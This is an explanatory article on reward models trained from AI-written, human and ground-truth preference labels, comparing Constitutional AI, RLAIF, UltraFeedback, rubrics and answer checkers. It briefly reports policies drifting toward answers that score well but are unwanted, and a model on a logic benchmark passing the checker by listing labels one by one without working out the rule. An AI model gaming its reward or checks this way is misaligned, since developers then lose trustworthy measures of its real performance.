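# Do preference pairs scored by ground truth set a limit on AI feedback for reward models?

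## Reward models, AI labels and the two claims about a limit

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use reward models late in a language model's training, once it can write fluent text and follow instructions, to steer it towards answers that score well. The reward model is itself trained on thousands of comparisons, each marking the better of two answers to the same question. For most of the method's history, people made these comparisons. Now another language model often makes them at a fraction of the cost, which raises the question of how good a reward model trained on such labels can become.

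When answers can be checked, as with sums or small computer programs, researchers can label the same pairs of answers twice, once using a model's judgment and once by checking which answer is correct. They draw two conclusions from this comparison that sound alike but rest on quite different assumptions. Some treat the reward model trained on the correct labels as the best that AI labels could achieve. Others treat the labelling model's accuracy on the checkable pairs as a sign of how far to trust it on pairs that nobody can check.

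### From a comparison to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual training method. The developer takes an existing language model, adds a small output layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and trains the combined model on the pairs. The number for answer A is its reward, r(A).

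A label gives only the winner, whereas a reward is a quantity, so training needs a bridge between them. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = e^r, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A), gives

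P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model until the labels in the data are as probable as it can make them, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the predicted probability that A beats B is 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since it depends only on the difference. The loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. The gradient with respect to the difference is also nearly three times as large in size when the label favours B (0.73 against 0.27), because that label contradicts the prediction.

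The formula has no term for who wrote the label or whether it was right. Suppose a labeller picks A-like answers over B-like answers 73% of the time. Across many such pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 1 in favour of A, even if B is the better answer every time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which much later work followed, interprets the difference in rewards as the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. With a different labeller, the difference represents that labeller's log odds.

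The reward model then steers the training of a second language model, the policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out the loop. The policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes the high-scoring answers a little more probable. Over many rounds the algorithm tries to maximise

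average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is usually the policy as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The reward model only approximates what its developers want, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards answers that score well but aren't what they want. A labelling mistake can therefore distort both the rewards and the behaviour of the policy trained on them.

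### Three sources of labels

Suppose a math problem asks for the final price of an 80-pound coat after a shop cuts the price by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. One answer is just "75", which is correct because the cut brings the price to 60 pounds and a quarter of 60 is 15. The other answer is three polished paragraphs. It restates the problem, explains that a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel out, adds a line headed "Check", and wrongly concludes that the coat costs 80 pounds. Training a reward model on this pair requires a label for which answer is better, and that label can come from three sources.

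A human annotator could mislabel a pair by preferring the fuller answer. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book, Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons: people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. In his example, an annotator chooses a fuller sentence about the French capital and the Eiffel Tower over "Paris." Both answers are right, so preferring the fuller one does no harm. In the coat example, a hurried annotator with the same preference who skipped the arithmetic would mark the answer with the wrong price as better.

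The label could also come from a judge, a language model that a developer asks to pick the better of two answers or to score one. The judge's comparisons or scores are called AI feedback when they are used as training labels, and preference training on them is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In constitutional AI, an influential early form of RLAIF, the judge applies a written list of principles. Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that the judge does.

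*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias by the same comparison, so a judge is biased wherever its preference probability differs from the human one. In the coat example, if most people would prefer the polished but wrong answer, a judge that reliably picks "75." counts as biased. The definition is sensible if the target is human preference, but the argument about limits concerns agreement with the facts, which has to be measured separately.

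People and AI judges also tend to make different kinds of errors. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of a chapter on the subject, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. If one tired annotator misreads the coat question, the next may still read it correctly. An AI judge that favors polished answers will mislabel the coat pair and most pairs like it, in the same direction. The rule is useful, but people share some biases too, as the preference for fuller answers in Lambert's example shows.

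The remaining source is ground truth, which means anything other than a judge's opinion that fixes which answer is better, such as a known solution, a unit test or the way somebody built the pair. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when one can measure correctness objectively against a definitive ground truth, for instance by comparing the final figure in an answer with the known figure. Such a checker marks "75." as the better answer in the coat pair, regardless of tone. Lambert also describes pairs whose label follows from how they were built. For example, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with the instruction to write only in lower case and once without it, and prefers the answer that follows the instruction.

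A reward model can learn from correct and incorrect solutions with the same loss as before, and Lambert notes that the result is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A researcher can therefore make a clean comparison by keeping the pairs, the base model and the training procedure and changing only the labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes such a swap, which kept every prompt and pair from a public collection of human votes on chatbot answers but replaced each human label with a judge's. A separate set of science and mathematics data in the same work has labels from ground-truth verifiers or from people with relevant expertise.

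Researchers often use "gold" for labels that they treat as correct. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for whatever preference labels came with each dataset. Those labels are opinions, and in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, they came from an AI. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as its "gold-standard" judge, both to train smaller judges and to grade policies. That is a reasonable way to run a controlled simulation, but the gold judge can be wrong, so a limit based on its labels is a limit on agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

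### The ceiling claim and the transfer claim

The word "ceiling" comes from an experimental design that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised at OpenAI. They wanted to know how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. They had a small model label a set of examples, trained a large model on those labels, and then trained the same large model on ground-truth labels "as a ceiling". The last of these was supposed to show everything the large model knew about the task, so that the distance below it would measure what the weak labels had failed to draw out. Reward modelling was one of their three test settings. With a judge in the place of the small model, the idea becomes the ceiling claim:

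*A reward model trained on AI labels does no better than one trained on ground-truth labels for the same pairs.*

Suppose two reward models are trained from the same base model, with the same procedure and on the same pairs. R(AI) is trained on the judge's labels and R(truth) on the correct labels. The claim is that accuracy(R(AI)) ≤ accuracy(R(truth)) on a given test of other pairs whose better answer is known.

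The claim applies only when the judge and the checker label the same pairs, so it doesn't cover a case where the judge labels a million pairs and the checker only a thousand. The test also has to measure what the ground truth settles. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out tone, style and safety. Labels for coat prices don't measure whether an answer is kind, so there is no reason to expect them to set the limit on a test of kindness.

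The claim also does not put the limit at the judge's own accuracy. Burns and colleagues chose their design partly because a strong model may already represent a task well enough to generalise past its supervisor's mistakes. A reward model could in principle be more accurate than the judge that labelled its data and still be less accurate than the same model trained on correct labels.

The transfer claim is about the judge itself:

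*A judge's accuracy on ground-truth-scored pairs shows how good its labels are on pairs that nothing can check.*

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer in 90% of maths pairs. An ambitious reading of the claim implies that roughly 90% of its labels on letters of condolence are also correct. A more modest reading implies only that, of two judges, the one with the better maths score is also the better judge of letters. Even the modest reading assumes that whatever makes a judge right about maths also helps it judge letters. No experiment can confirm this directly on the letters, because they have no answer key.

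Le and colleagues draw a related distinction for reward models. They test a model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and, separately, on other datasets in the same broad category, where the prompts, answer style and labelling rules all differ. Every dataset has labels, so they can measure how the model performs on each one. The transfer claim involves a larger step, to pairs that have no scores to check the model against.

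The ceiling claim gives an upper limit on quality, while the transfer claim is that a test score is an assurance about cases outside the test. An invented example shows how one can hold without the other. In a set of 100 maths pairs, the polished answer is correct in 90, and the terse answer is correct in the other 10, like the coat pair. A judge that always picks the more polished answer scores 90%. A reward model trained on that judge's labels will learn to prefer polish, and will get about 90% on fresh pairs with the same mix. A second reward model, trained on the correct labels, can use the ten pairs in which the polished answer loses to learn to tell correctness from polish. It should do at least as well as the first, which is consistent with the ceiling claim.

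Now the developer asks the same judge to compare answers written for people who are wondering whether to leave their jobs, and it again picks the more polished one. If the polished advice is better only half the time, the judge is right half the time, no better than chance. The transfer claim then fails completely, and the developer could not have predicted this from the 90% score alone. The problem shows up only when the maths pairs are split by whether the polished answer was correct. The judge got all 90 of the pairs where it was correct and none of the other 10.

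### Where developers rely on AI labels

The transfer claim would matter little if judges mainly labelled maths, because a developer with a checker can use that instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time, takes very little compute, and gives a policy fewer ways to exploit it than a learned reward model does. The guide concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, also write that training on verifiable rewards does not extend easily to tasks whose quality nobody can check directly, and that human or AI feedback remains the predominant method for those tasks.

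The division appears within single training programmes. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. Tasks without a checker use a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. The boundary is somewhat blurred, since the same developers also use a model to verify answers in science and mathematics. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a wider move, in domains where ground truth is undefined, from deterministic checkers to judges that score answers against rubrics (weighted lists of criteria).

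The coat problem gets harder in those domains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that without a reference answer, the text alone is not enough to tell a fabricated but plausible reasoning step from a valid one. A sceptical reader can still check the polished answer about the coat by doing the sum, but no such calculation exists for ethical deliberation, one of the survey's examples of a task with no ground truth. A developer who wants an accuracy figure for a judge therefore has to measure it on maths, code and similar material, where a checker could have replaced the judge, and rely on the transfer claim for everything else.

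## How AI-written comparisons are made and turned into a reward model

One of the first large uses of AI labels was to judge harmlessness, which no program can check. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant without human labels on which of two answers was less harmful. A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) put human labels and AI labels on the same pairs and compared the results. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but the recipes are still worth studying because most later methods change only a step or two.

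### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it would go along with most harmful requests. They collected 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers; people had written 42,496 and a language model generated the rest. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app for it.

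In the first stage, the model revises such answers by following two instructions, one to point out what is harmful in its answer and one to rewrite the answer in light of that critique. The wifi answer becomes a warning that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. Each pair of instructions expresses one of 16 principles, which together form the constitution, and each of the four rounds of revision uses a principle drawn at random. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for the largest models, leaving them out made almost no difference to how harmless the revisions were.

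Comparisons first appear in the second stage, where the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate judge, usually a plain pretrained language model, receives a few worked examples, then the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the basic version, the researchers take the probabilities the judge gives to the two options, without having it write anything, and rescale them to add up to one. If the probabilities are 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

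This is a soft label, and the reward model's loss has to accommodate it. Write q for the share that goes to A and d for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The loss on the pair is then

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, or d = log(q / (1 − q)). For q = 0.75, the best gap is log 3, about 1.1. A hard label, with q = 1, has no best gap, since the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an option given 75% was the better one about 75% of the time.

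They also let the judge reason before it answered. The reasoning nearly always committed the judge to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Forcing every probability into the range from 40% to 60% helped. Under the formula, no label could then imply a reward gap larger than log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. This limits how much a wrong label can shift the reward model, though the shift is still in the wrong direction.

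The reward model, which the paper calls a preference model, was trained on one AI comparison for each of the 182,831 harmful prompts and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People therefore supplied about 43% of the labels. They had also written the principles and the judge's worked examples, and had labelled the data behind the original helpful assistant. The last step was ordinary reinforcement learning against this reward model, starting from the model produced in the first stage.

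Crowdworkers who chatted with the assistants found the new one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human harm labels. This doesn't clearly show that the judge's labels were better, because the human labels were collected under different instructions from those used in the evaluation. The workers who supplied the labels were asked only to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose a canned refusal. The workers who evaluated the finished assistants were told to prefer an answer that engages with the request when both were equally harmless.

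Bai and colleagues tested candidate judges on 438 comparisons, using their own opinions of which answer was better as the answer key. Models scored well over 90% on the 221 older and easier comparisons, and the trend on the full set suggested that judges above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is an early instance of the transfer claim, in which good scores on 438 pairs with an answer key supported the use of AI labels on 182,831 pairs without one.

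### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues at Google used three public datasets in which people had already marked the better of two summaries, the more helpful of two replies or the less harmful of two replies. This let them reuse the same pairs with AI labels in place of the human ones.

The researchers used the large version of PaLM 2 as the judge and gave it a description of the task, sometimes a few examples, and the two candidates. For summaries, they first prompted it to explain which was better in coherence, accuracy and coverage. They then added that explanation to a second prompt, which called for an answer of "1" or "2", and turned the probabilities of these two tokens into a soft label. Because the order of the candidates can affect the judge's choice, they repeated the procedure with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A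 a 90% probability of being better when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, the average is 50%, and the label correctly shows no preference.

The table gives the main figures from Lee and colleagues. Judge agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matched the human label, using the best prompt for each task. Reward model accuracy is agreement with human labels on pairs held back from training. For summaries and helpfulness, the last two columns show how often human evaluators preferred the finished policy to the model it started from. For harmlessness, they show the share of replies that evaluators rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model.

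| Task | Judge agreement | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

Human annotators of the summary data agreed with each other only 73–77% of the time, so 78% is a respectable score for the judge. That score is slightly inflated, though, because the researchers measured it only on summaries where the human annotator was confident. The judge's size mattered more than the prompt. The best prompts scored one to three points higher than the plainest one, while the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries.

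The reward model columns fit the pattern that the ceiling claim predicts, with human opinion in place of ground truth. In all three tasks, the human labels gave the more accurate reward model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the human training labels and the test labels coming from the same distribution. The test measures agreement with people, so it is bound to favour labels written by similar people.

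The advantage didn't carry over to the policies. Evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, neither significantly different from an even split, and it was clearly ahead on harmlessness. A further experiment compared labels made with the plainest prompt against labels made with detailed instructions and written reasoning. The plain labels gave the more accurate reward model for summaries, 77.9% against 74.2%, but evaluators preferred the policy trained with the detailed-prompt labels 59% of the time. A single pair of policies can't establish a rule, but it does show that a limit on a reward model's accuracy needn't limit the policy trained with it.

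A reward model may score answers less well than the judge whose comparisons it was trained on. When a small judge directly scored the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model based on the same judge's comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that copying the judge's preferences into another model loses information, and that the reward model becomes outdated as the policy's answers drift away from those it learned on.

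Adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone, but AI labels were cheaper. At 2023 rates, the researchers estimated that a comparison cost 6 cents from an AI judge and 67 cents from a person. In *Lecture 7*, a 2026 talk from the course that goes with his book, Lambert puts AI feedback below one cent per prompt and human data at one to ten dollars or more.

### What later methods add from outside

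Lambert describes AI feedback as spreading from pairwise labels to evaluation and then to written scoring criteria. These methods work very differently, but a useful way to assess their limits is to ask what each one adds that the model being trained doesn't already have.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a stronger judge, GPT-4. For each of 63,967 prompts, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield about 340,000 comparisons. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers and the reward model couldn't use style as a shortcut. The outside information comes from GPT-4's knowledge and taste, and from reference answers for some of the prompts.

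A reward model trained only on these scores correctly predicted human preferences in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. When Cui and colleagues added human comparisons to the training data, the average rose to 71.0%. The gain came almost entirely from the three datasets whose training pairs were added. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The simplest reading is that the human labels taught the model patterns specific to particular datasets more than how to judge quality in general, which fits the explanation Lee's team gave for its own reward models.

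*West-of-N* (2024) uses an existing reward model, rather than an outside judge, to create new preference pairs. The model scores N answers to the same prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair. A second reward model then trains on equal parts old and new pairs. The gains on held-out human preferences were comparable to those from collecting more human data and larger than those from standard RLAIF labels.

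It is surprising that this method works, since it adds no new information about which answers are good. It probably works partly because pairs with a large reward gap are easy to label. If the first reward model is well calibrated, it orders a pair correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% of the time when the gap is 4. The method discards the answers in the middle, whose order is less certain. It doesn't correct consistent errors, though. If the first reward model overrates long answers, the highest-scoring of the N answers will often be long and the lowest-scoring short, and the second reward model will learn the same error from clearer examples.

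In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), the reward model is itself a language model that names the better answer, in some versions after writing out its reasoning. Preference data contain verdicts but no reasoning, so either a stronger model writes the reasoning, or the reward model produces its own attempts and trains on those that end in the labelled verdict, a procedure known as STaR. A variant also uses the failed attempts as examples to avoid. Unless a stronger model helps, the label is the only outside information, and a wrong label causes STaR to select faulty reasoning. If somebody has marked the polished answer about the 80-pound coat as the better one, STaR will keep only the reasoning that ends in the wrong price.

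Reasoning judges can become very good at reproducing the labels they are trained on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used pairs of stories labelled by a gold judge. A judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with those labels 60.0% of the time before training, 60.7% after STaR, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. Judges that reasoned beat judges that only answered at every size in the study.

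But the gold judge agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of a separate set of story pairs. If that rate and the small judge's 83.2% agreement with the gold judge both held on one set of pairs, the small judge could agree with readers on anywhere from 62% to 96% of them. The rate would be 62% if the small judge departed from the gold judge only where the gold judge agreed with readers, and 96% if it departed only where the gold judge disagreed with them.

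*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), also about stories, uses several outside models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It keeps a pair only if all of them choose the same story in both orders, and then treats their verdict as "ground truth". The accuracy of these labels depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 729 pairs in 1,000 and all three are wrong on one, so 99.9% of the surviving labels are correct. If they all make the same mistakes, they are wrong on the same 100 pairs, and only 90% of the surviving labels are correct.

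### Rubrics and human-verified labels

A rubric defines what "better" means, so the judge doesn't have to. In Lambert's example, the prompt is a request to a museum curator for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric includes hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. The judge marks each answer against these items, and the combined score can be used directly as a reward or to pick the better of two answers.

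Counting to five is close to checking against ground truth, but whether a sentence stimulates curiosity is still a matter of opinion. A rubric can also supply a fact that the judge lacks. An item requiring "final price: 75 pounds" would let even a judge that is poor at percentages mark the coat problem correctly. This works only if whoever wrote the item got the answer right. In one common approach that Lambert describes, a language model writes 7 to 20 weighted items for each prompt from general instructions. If that model writes 80 pounds as the answer, every judge that applies the rubric faithfully will reward the mistake.

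In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reintroduced human checking, but only a small amount relative to the size of their collection. They began with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and trained on 26 million. In the first of two stages, human annotators labelled a small "gold" set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

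A group of strong language models then labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these "silver" labels, tested it on the gold set, and used the results to choose what to label next. For each gold pair that the model got wrong, they selected eight similar unlabelled pairs, but they selected only one for a pair that it got right with 90% confidence. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. The second stage involved no human labelling and used the best reward model so far, together with one trained only on human-verified labels, to choose which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep.

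The comparisons therefore draw on several outside sources: the opinions of strong models, human judgment and some ground truth from the search engine and the running code. One 8-billion-parameter version of the reward model averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which was nearly nine times as large. On pairs with an unambiguously correct answer, it scored 75.1%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judges, scored 67.1% and 69.2%. These scores don't show that the reward model surpassed its teachers, because its labels came from a group of models that had been given human examples.

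Liu, Zeng and colleagues also report a result that counts against careless use of the transfer claim. They compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench, the standard test, and on seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores climbed from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes did not change. All of these tests have answer keys. If a high score on one is such a poor predictor of scores on the others, there is little reason to expect it to be a better predictor of performance on pairs that have no key.

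### What laboratories do now

The early debate over whether AI feedback works ended in its favour. Lambert writes that it "became the default", and Manning's summary of his chapter describes mixed pipelines that send hard or sensitive cases to people and the rest to AI judges. Lambert adds that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study has established the right balance of human and AI feedback across all domains. Laboratories rarely report building specialised judges. In his view, frontier models already get so much training in judging that a separate judge is seldom worth building unless the task depends on private data.

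Anthropic still works from a constitution, but Lambert cautions that the company's methods have changed substantially since 2022, so its use of a constitution doesn't mean it still follows the recipe above.

Some AI feedback no longer uses comparisons. In Lambert's account of Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, a judge reads the model's attempts at a task and looks for common bugs. Where it finds one, it inserts a hint, and the model learns to continue as it would have with the hint in view. The ceiling claim is about two sets of labels on the same pairs, so it doesn't apply to this method, which has no pairs to relabel and no reward model to train.

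### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

In early debates about RLAIF, Lambert says, he heard the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. The experiments above allow a rough test of it.

Human annotators are noisy, agreeing with each other on only 73–77% of summary comparisons. Whether AI judges are less noisy depends on what counts as noise. A judge that always takes its most probable next token will give the same label every time, but that label can still depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the candidates. In 18% of summary pairs, the large PaLM 2 chose the same position after the two candidates were swapped. When Lee and colleagues had it write 16 separate explanations with the randomness turned up and averaged the verdicts, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. Fixing the settings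 makes the labels consistent but doesn't remove this arbitrariness. If the resulting mistakes are unrelated to any feature of the answers, they are random errors, and a reward model can average them out over many pairs, as it does with tired annotators' mistakes.

The other half of the rule is true almost by definition when the target is human preference, because any lasting difference from that preference counts as the judge's bias. When the target is something else, people also make systematic errors, meaning errors tied to a feature of the answers. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured evasive answers across a large dataset, and a reward model learned to favour them too.

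Length is a less certain case. The policies in the Google experiment wrote summaries of about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. Correcting statistically for length lowered the AI-labelled policy's win rate from 71% to 59% and the human-labelled policy's from 73% to 61%. Some of the extra length may have been useful content, but evaluators probably also rewarded length itself.

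The rule also doesn't account for how easy a bias is to fix once someone notices it. When the constitutional policy became too preachy, Bai and colleagues reworded the principles to discourage accusatory answers, and its behaviour seemed to improve. An AI judge can relabel every pair overnight under the new wording, but to undo the crowdworkers' preference for refusals, the team would have had to pay people to redo the comparisons.

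Noticing the bias is harder, because another judge or crowd may share it and more labels from the same source will only repeat it. To separate a judge's systematic errors from its random ones, a developer needs pairs whose better answer doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

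## How preference pairs are scored by ground truth

Researchers have four ways to decide which of two answers is better without asking the judge they want to test. They can check the final answer or run tests on it. They can build the pair so they know the winner in advance. In a simulation, they can treat a strong model's judgments as the truth, and in a game or control task they can use the score. What the label means depends on the method, but it is always narrower than "this answer is better".

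### Checking the final answer

A checker accepts or rejects each of several answers to the same prompt, and an accepted answer and a rejected one form a preference pair. The prompt must be a question with a known answer, a programming task with tests, or an instruction that a script can verify.

The name "Ground-Truth-as-a-Judge" for this method comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). NVIDIA collected answers to each prompt from several of its intermediate models. For problems from GSM8K and MATH, two public maths datasets, it compared each answer with the dataset's answer. For instructions such as "three paragraphs", it used a Python program to check whether each answer complied. Each pair then had a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one.

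Most of NVIDIA's prompts had no objective answer. At first, the company had a language model compare the two answers twice, once in each order, and kept the pair only if the verdict stayed the same. It later switched to its own reward model, trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples, because that model was more accurate on the RewardBench pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The reward model was right 87% of the time and the language model 54%, slightly better than chance. NVIDIA thus relied on a form of the transfer claim, because it used accuracy on pairs with known labels to choose a labeller for prompts with no objective answer.

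All these pairs were used to train the policy, not the reward model. So Nemotron-4 doesn't test the ceiling claim, which is about reward models, though it does show how a developer can combine several kinds of label.

A checked label shows only that the final answer matches the key under the checker's rules, not that the reasoning is sound. Suppose one answer to the coat problem uses the rule that a 25% cut followed by a 25% rise always loses 5 pounds, and concludes that the coat costs 75. The rule is false, since the loss depends on the starting price. Another answer works through the percentages correctly but adds 60 and 15 to make 85. The checker ranks the first answer higher because 75 matches the key.

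In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that whether a correct answer reached through flawed steps should be accepted depends on what the developer intends to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, accepting that answer is a false acceptance. In one logic benchmark they describe, the checker examined only the predicted labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels one by one instead of working out the rule behind them.

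### When the checker is wrong

Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on one of the harder datasets. For example, a checker may not recognise that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same answer.

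In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the answer key to a probability question was 448/15625, and the checker rejected the same number written as 0.028672. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the key, so "seventy-five pounds" could fail where "75" passes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites.

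Even when the checker accepts 86% of correct answers, these mistakes can make up a large share of the rejected answers in preference pairs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 86% of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker rejects all 100 wrong ones and 126 of the 900 correct ones, so more than half of the rejected answers are correct. If the model is right only half the time, about 12% of the rejected answers are correct. If it is always right, every pair for that question comes from the checker's mistakes.

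When both answers in a pair are correct, the preferred answer is the one in notation the checker recognises. This error is systematic, so a reward model can learn it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Huang and colleagues found that checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

Tests for computer programs tend to err the other way, by accepting programs that fail on untested cases. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. But stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were wrong.

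The answer key can also be wrong. NVIDIA examined the 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and found 13 errors.

Having a language model compare each answer with the key instead reintroduces a judge's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that, on 500 items, a rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language model made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. One of the answers the model accepted had miscopied the sum in the question and left the answer box empty. Huang and colleagues got better results by using a model only to recheck answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. This combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

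### Building a pair with a known winner

A developer can also score pairs for open-ended prompts by deliberately making one answer worse. The label is then based on how the answers were produced, so nobody has to read them.

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) built each preference pair from two versions of a prompt. One version asked for, say, a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and the reply to the first was always labelled as preferred. The researchers kept the wording of the two versions as similar as possible so that the replies would differ in little else. They used about 40,000 prompts for each of three tasks: harmless dialogue, helpful dialogue and story outlines. LLaMA models with 7 or 30 billion parameters, weak by present standards, wrote the replies.

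The researchers compared this method with standard RLAIF, in which a judge of the same size labels two replies to an identical prompt. On 2,000 pairs with human labels, the reward models agreed with people at these rates:

| Size of the model that made the data | Task | RLAIF labels | Labels fixed by the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Harmlessness | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion | Helpfulness | 60.6% | 64.4% |
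| 30 billion | Harmlessness | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| 30 billion | Helpfulness | 66.2% | 66.7% |

The constructed labels did better in every row, but 52.4% is close to chance. A reply's origin is therefore a poor predictor of which reply people would call less harmful, although the human labels may contain errors and biases.

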